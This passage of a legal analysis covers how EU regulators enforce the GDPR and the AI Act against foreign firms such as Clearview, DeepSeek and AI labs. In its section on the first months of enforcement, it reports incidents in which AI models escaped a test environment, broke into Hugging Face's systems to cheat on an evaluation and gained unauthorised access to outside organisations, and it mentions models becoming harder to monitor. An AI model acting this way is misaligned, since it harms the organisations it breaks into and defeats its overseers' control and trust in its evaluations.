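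A British ruling does not bind courts or authorities in the EU, where only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 3(2) means. But the Court of Justice has not ruled on the point, and a court in the EU might well find the British judges' reasoning useful. They interpreted the EU's GDPR as well as the UK version, because some of the processing took place before the EU regulation ceased to apply in Britain at the end of 2020. They also drew on EU case law and the European Data Protection Board's guidelines.

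### The Illinois block

Clearview has said it would struggle to comply with a deletion order, but it has already excluded Illinois from its service. After a settlement there on 4 May 2022, two weeks before the British fine, it blocked searches of photographs whose location data placed them in the state. It also stopped making vectors from images that had Illinois metadata, came from servers with Illinois IP addresses or came from websites with words such as "Chicago" in their URLs.

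The block must miss many photographs of people in Illinois, because Clearview estimated in January 2022 that only 2% of its images carried location data. A similar block for France or Italy would miss many people too, but it would be better than nothing. Clearview was willing to do this much where an American court could hold it to a settlement.

Lawsuits in the United States have not been a sure way to get money from Clearview either. In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a class-action settlement, as Bilyk (2026) reports in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn't represent everyone involved, judges say*.

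### Why the fines are hard to collect

An authority can seize money or property in its own country, but Clearview has no known assets in the EU. The authority would have to ask an American court to enforce the fine, and American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court distinguished judgments that punish a wrong against the public from those that compensate a private person. A GDPR fine punishes the company and goes to the state, so it probably falls under the rule. An American court would be more likely to enforce a court award of compensation to someone in Clearview's database.

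Even officially notifying Clearview of a fine can be difficult. In April 2025, Guido Scorza of the Italian authority said he was working with the US Federal Trade Commission to do so for a fine from 2022. He suggested that an American judge could then order the company to comply. That seems optimistic for the fine itself, since US courts traditionally do not enforce foreign fines.

The Dutch authority had asked for a study of the problem before it fined Clearview. Kastlová (2024) completed the *Report on the extraterritorial enforcement of the GDPR* for the European Data Protection Board in April, a month before the Dutch decision. According to the report's introduction, the Board's main question was how authorities could legally collect fines in the United States.

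Article 50 of the GDPR requires authorities to take "appropriate steps" towards mutual assistance with other countries, including help with investigations, but it does not oblige any other country to collect a fine. *Report on international data protection enforcement cooperation* (Kastlová, 2026) analysed survey responses from 18 authorities in the European Economic Area and in countries whose data protection the EU considers adequate. Most appeared to read Article 50 narrowly, and none reported a binding bilateral agreement on enforcement. Half had formally cooperated with an authority in a third country at most once in five years.

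About a third said they would benefit from help enforcing decisions against companies outside their jurisdiction. National law often restricts such help. The French authority, for example, can give a foreign counterpart investigative help only under a binding agreement that the French foreign ministry has concluded. The Federal Trade Commission can help foreign agencies only if the practices they are pursuing are substantially similar to ones it could pursue itself. The survey covered countries on relatively good terms over data protection, so cooperation with other countries is probably weaker.

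Kastlová recommends treaties under which countries would recognise each other's decisions or help enforce them. Competition authorities already have detailed agreements on sharing information and assisting investigations, which could serve as a model. A treaty on fines would be harder to negotiate, because each government would have to collect penalties from its own companies for conduct that may be lawful at home.

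Some authorities and campaigners have turned their attention to the people who run Clearview. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it would investigate whether it could hold the directors personally liable. In October 2025, noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers with Austrian prosecutors. Austria's data protection act makes some deliberate misuse of personal data a crime, so managers could risk prison, particularly if they travelled to Europe. A complaint only asks prosecutors to investigate, and it is unclear whether they have acted on this one.

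### Unpaid fines in Ireland

Even companies within a regulator's reach may not pay quickly. Many large American technology companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission issues many of the largest GDPR fines. By September 2026 it had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, less than 0.5 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

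The cause is different in Ireland, where a court must confirm a fine before it becomes payable and companies can delay this for years by appealing. If they lose, they have offices, bank accounts and revenue in the EU from which the state can collect. Clearview, by contrast, can ignore a final decision from Italy with few immediate consequences. The amount collected so far is therefore a poor measure of the Irish authority's power over these companies, though the delay weakens the fines as a deterrent.

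### Should a law claim reach that it cannot enforce?

The legal scholar Dan Svantesson distinguishes "bark jurisdiction", where a state asserts that its law applies, from "bite jurisdiction", where it can also enforce that law. So far, European regulators have mostly asserted jurisdiction over Clearview without being able to enforce their decisions. One objection to laws that a state can't enforce abroad is that they put foreign companies that pay to comply at a disadvantage to competitors that don't. If regulators repeatedly fail to collect fines, companies may also learn that they can safely ignore the law.

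A law can influence a company through its customers and partners even if no authority can collect a fine. In 2021 the Swedish data protection authority fined Sweden's police about €250,000 for using Clearview unlawfully, and the police could hardly refuse to pay. By the time of the British fine, Clearview served only clients outside the UK and the EU, probably in part because of this kind of pressure. Blocking a website or removing an app from stores can hurt a consumer service, but it would do little to a company that no longer has European customers.

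Clearview's conduct also suggests that the decisions matter to it. It would have little reason to contest the British order for four years if it thought the order was worthless, although it may simply want to sell in Britain again.

This reply is more convincing for companies that want European business than for Clearview. European law may have kept Clearview's service out of the hands of European police, but it has not removed Europeans from the database. An Italian's photograph can still appear in a search by a police force in Brazil, and the Italian authority has no practical way to stop it. The objection is largely right about fines against a company that has no assets in Europe and sells only outside it. But narrowing Article 3(2) would not help the people in the photographs, and it would remove a legal basis that a future treaty or American court order could build on.

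## Enforcement against foreign AI developers

Regulators have more leverage over most foreign AI developers than they had over Clearview, because these developers want European users. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, acted against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot had just become popular worldwide.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

On 28 January 2025, after a complaint from the consumer organisation Altroconsumo, the Garante asked the two companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and where they stored it. They had 20 days to reply and did so the next day, according to D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*. The order that followed, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), records their answer that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that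 they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

On 30 January the Garante ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. It found that they "unquestionably" offered the service there, so Article 3(2)(a) of the GDPR applied. The app was no longer in app stores, but the website still worked and existing users could log in. The Garante also found that the companies had no representative in the EU, stored data in China without the required safeguards and had failed to cooperate.

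The order's reasoning on territorial scope is thin. Under recital 23, the fact that people in Italy can open a website is not enough to show that a company intends to offer services there, and DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English. The app is better evidence of that intention because developers choose the countries where Apple and Google offer their apps, although many choose all of them.

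The Garante did not impose a fine, but it warned that ignoring the order could lead to one, and to a criminal penalty under Italian law. It also opened a wider investigation, whose outcome is unclear. The companies had removed the app before the order, and an order to stop processing data does not block a website.

### Berlin's report to Apple and Google

In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or to withdraw its apps from German app stores. DeepSeek did neither, and on 27 June Kamp reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

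An app store that receives such a report must examine it and decide what to do. It does not have to remove the app, but it risks losing its protection from liability if it knowingly keeps illegal content. It is unclear whether Apple or Google removed DeepSeek from their German stores as a result.

Acting through an intermediary avoids the problem that made the fines against Clearview ineffective, because Apple and Google have subsidiaries, large revenues and legal duties of their own in Europe. The drawbacks are that a private company decides whether the app is illegal, the developer's website stays online, and data already in China stays there. This approach also works only on a developer that has European users to lose.

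### Who enforces the AI Act

Romano points out in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* that the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and transparency did not yet apply when the Garante acted. If they had, Romano suggests, the decision would have required further safeguards from the Act. However, the Garante could not have enforced the rules on models, because only the European Commission can, through its AI Office.

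The AI Office and national authorities divide the supervision of AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's own chatbot. It also supervises systems that are part of the very large platforms and search engines designated under the DSA. National authorities supervise most other systems, such as a recruitment tool that a start-up builds on another company's model.

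Foreign developers of general-purpose models therefore deal mainly with one regulator under the Act, whereas Clearview faced separate decisions in five countries. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that this avoids the fragmentation that has slowed GDPR enforcement. However, the national authorities can impose larger fines in some cases, such as up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher, for a prohibited practice under Article 99.

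### Authorised representatives

Article 54 requires a foreign provider to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes a guide to the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 22 sets a similar requirement for providers of high-risk systems, but it will not apply until the other high-risk rules do.

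These representatives have more duties than their counterparts under the GDPR. A model provider's representative must check that the provider has drawn up the required technical documentation and keep a copy for ten years. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This alerts the AI Office early to a possible breach, but doesn't give it any new assets from which to collect a fine.

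### The Commission's powers over models

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may ask for source code, model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may ask for as much access as the developer gives its own employees, and may require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. EU officials cannot themselves retrieve weights stored in a data centre in Texas, however, so they still depend on the developer to grant access.

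Under Article 93 the Commission can require a provider to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also accept a provider's commitments and make them binding, much as it does in competition cases. In urgent cases, if it finds an apparent infringement, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Christoph also gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but this appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 lists both refusals among the grounds for the full fine. The Commission has five years to impose a fine and, once its decision is final, five years to enforce it, although each step it takes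 restarts the five-year period.

Collecting fines abroad remains a problem. EU member states can enforce a Commission fine through their own courts, but American and Chinese courts have no duty to enforce it. Unlike the data protection authorities, however, the Commission can threaten a developer's access to the whole EU market.

Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 also have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. The later deadline applies to the models that DeepSeek's chatbot used when the Garante intervened.

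### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026. Before then, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports slightly fewer staff in the unit, which evaluates models. Both figures for the unit are small for the task. The Swiss think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the Office.

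Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents foreign model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Two days later, Euractiv published an interview in which Virkkunen described two sets of requests (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

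One set of requests went to some developers of the most advanced models, whom Virkkunen did not name. The Commission asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The other set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine.

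The requests about security followed two incidents that summer. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan reports that they did this to cheat on an evaluation. In the other incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

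The Commission's public warnings became sharper in September. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. According to Constantin's account of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed the requests in a speech that day, again without naming the recipients.

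In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, according to a report that cites a Commission spokesperson and is summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A group of campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The Commission does not appear to have used any of those powers by early December.

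It may not have the power to act on the incidents at all. Constantin reports that lawyers consider testing to be outside the Act because of its research exemption, Article 2(8). That exemption applies only before release, so the argument is good for a model that nobody outside the company has used but much weaker for one already on sale in the EU. Stan describes one of the escaped OpenAI models as the company's flagship, so the exemption may not cover the whole incident.

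The investigation also shows that a rule about the EU market can lead regulators to examine work done abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic come under the Act because they supply models in the EU, but the Commission is asking about security and testing at American laboratories.

### What the output rule can require now

The Commission's powers over models do not depend on the output rule, which covers only AI systems. That rule currently has less effect than its wording suggests, because lawmakers postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. For example, the Indian service that scores job applicants for a Dutch employer is one of the clearest cases the rule covers, but it has no high-risk duties yet.

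The Act's bans already apply. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists eight that took effect in February 2025, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. A ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban on emotion recognition could apply to a contractor in India that uses AI to infer the emotions of a Dutch company's employees from recorded calls and sends the results to their manager.

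Transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. They cover both providers and deployers (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). A Brazilian studio that makes a deepfake video for a Portuguese advertiser would probably have to disclose that the video is artificial. The softened duty to help staff understand AI is also in force.

### Three kinds of foreign firm

Whether these tools work depends largely on what the firm has in the EU. The table compares a large developer with an Irish subsidiary and European revenue, a chatbot company with users but no office or assets in Europe, and a contractor abroad that sends its system's output to an EU customer.

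| Tool | Developer with a subsidiary | Chatbot company with users only | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Collectable in the EU, perhaps after years of appeals | Very hard to collect | Very hard to collect |
| Demand for information or access | Strong, since refusal can lead to a collectable fine | Works if the company wants to keep its EU users | Depends mostly on cooperation |
| Restriction or withdrawal | Costs the developer revenue | Can work through app stores, less well on websites | The contractor has no system on the EU market to withdraw |
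| Pressure on others | Rarely needed | App stores and payment companies | The EU customer, mainly under the GDPR |

Regulators can use every enforcement tool against a developer with an EU subsidiary, so the main obstacles are delay and the AI Office's small staff. The developer also has a reason to cooperate long before it is fined, because an order to withdraw its model could cost it far more than a fine of 3% of turnover.

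For the chatbot company, the outcome of enforcement depends on how much it values its European users. If they pay for subscriptions, an authority might be able to seize payments that pass through European banks, but a free service has no such payments to seize. If the company ignores the authorities, they can ask app stores to remove its app and, where national law allows, have internet providers block its website, although users can get around a block.

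Withdrawal also does little once a company has released a model's weights for anyone to download. The company can stop offering them, but copies remain on other people's computers and websites. A recall works much better on a model that runs only on the developer's own servers.

The contractor is the hardest to reach, although the output rule was meant to cover such firms. It may not even need a representative when the high-risk rules begin, because Article 22 requires one only from providers that make a system available on the EU market. Its customer may have no duties under the Act, because an employer that receives only scores does not use the AI system itself and so may not count as a deployer.

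The GDPR is more useful here because the Dutch authority can fine the employer for breaking its own duties to applicants, just as the Swedish authority fined the police who used Clearview. But if the output contains no personal data, as with an AI-generated safety report on a bridge, authorities cannot use the GDPR this way and would have to rely on other laws that bind the customer, or on the contractor's wish to keep its EU business.

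### The American objection

The US government has objected to EU digital rules since early 2025, but most of its complaints have been about laws other than the AI Act. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and said the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening control over American technology companies. His specific complaints were about the DSA's content rules and the cost of GDPR compliance for small firms.

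Ten days later President Trump signed a memorandum against foreign taxes, fines and regulations that the administration considered unfair to American companies. The accompanying White House fact sheet named the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules discriminated against American technology companies. The Commission replied that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory. In December, after the US Trade Representative threatened to retaliate against European service companies, the Commission added that its rules apply equally to every company operating in the EU.

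The administration has also opposed the AI rules themselves. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object to its draft code of practice for general-purpose models. In 2026 the disagreement was more about whether to regulate AI at all. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen acknowledged Washington's view that international regulation would harm innovation, but argued that good rules build the trust innovation needs and said the EU would keep enforcing its own. A month earlier, Virkkunen had argued that the United States was arriving at the same protections through its courts and state laws, according to *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026).

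The Commission's answer about its own territory is convincing for companies that sell models in the EU. The Act applies to the French developer Mistral as well as to OpenAI, and an American company that finds the conditions too burdensome can keep its model out of the EU. The burden is uneven because most of the leading developers are American, but that does not by itself make the rules discriminatory.

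The answer is less convincing for a company that never chose to enter the EU market. If a court reads the output rule literally, the Canadian software company whose customer forwards a report to Madrid cannot avoid the Act by staying out of that market.
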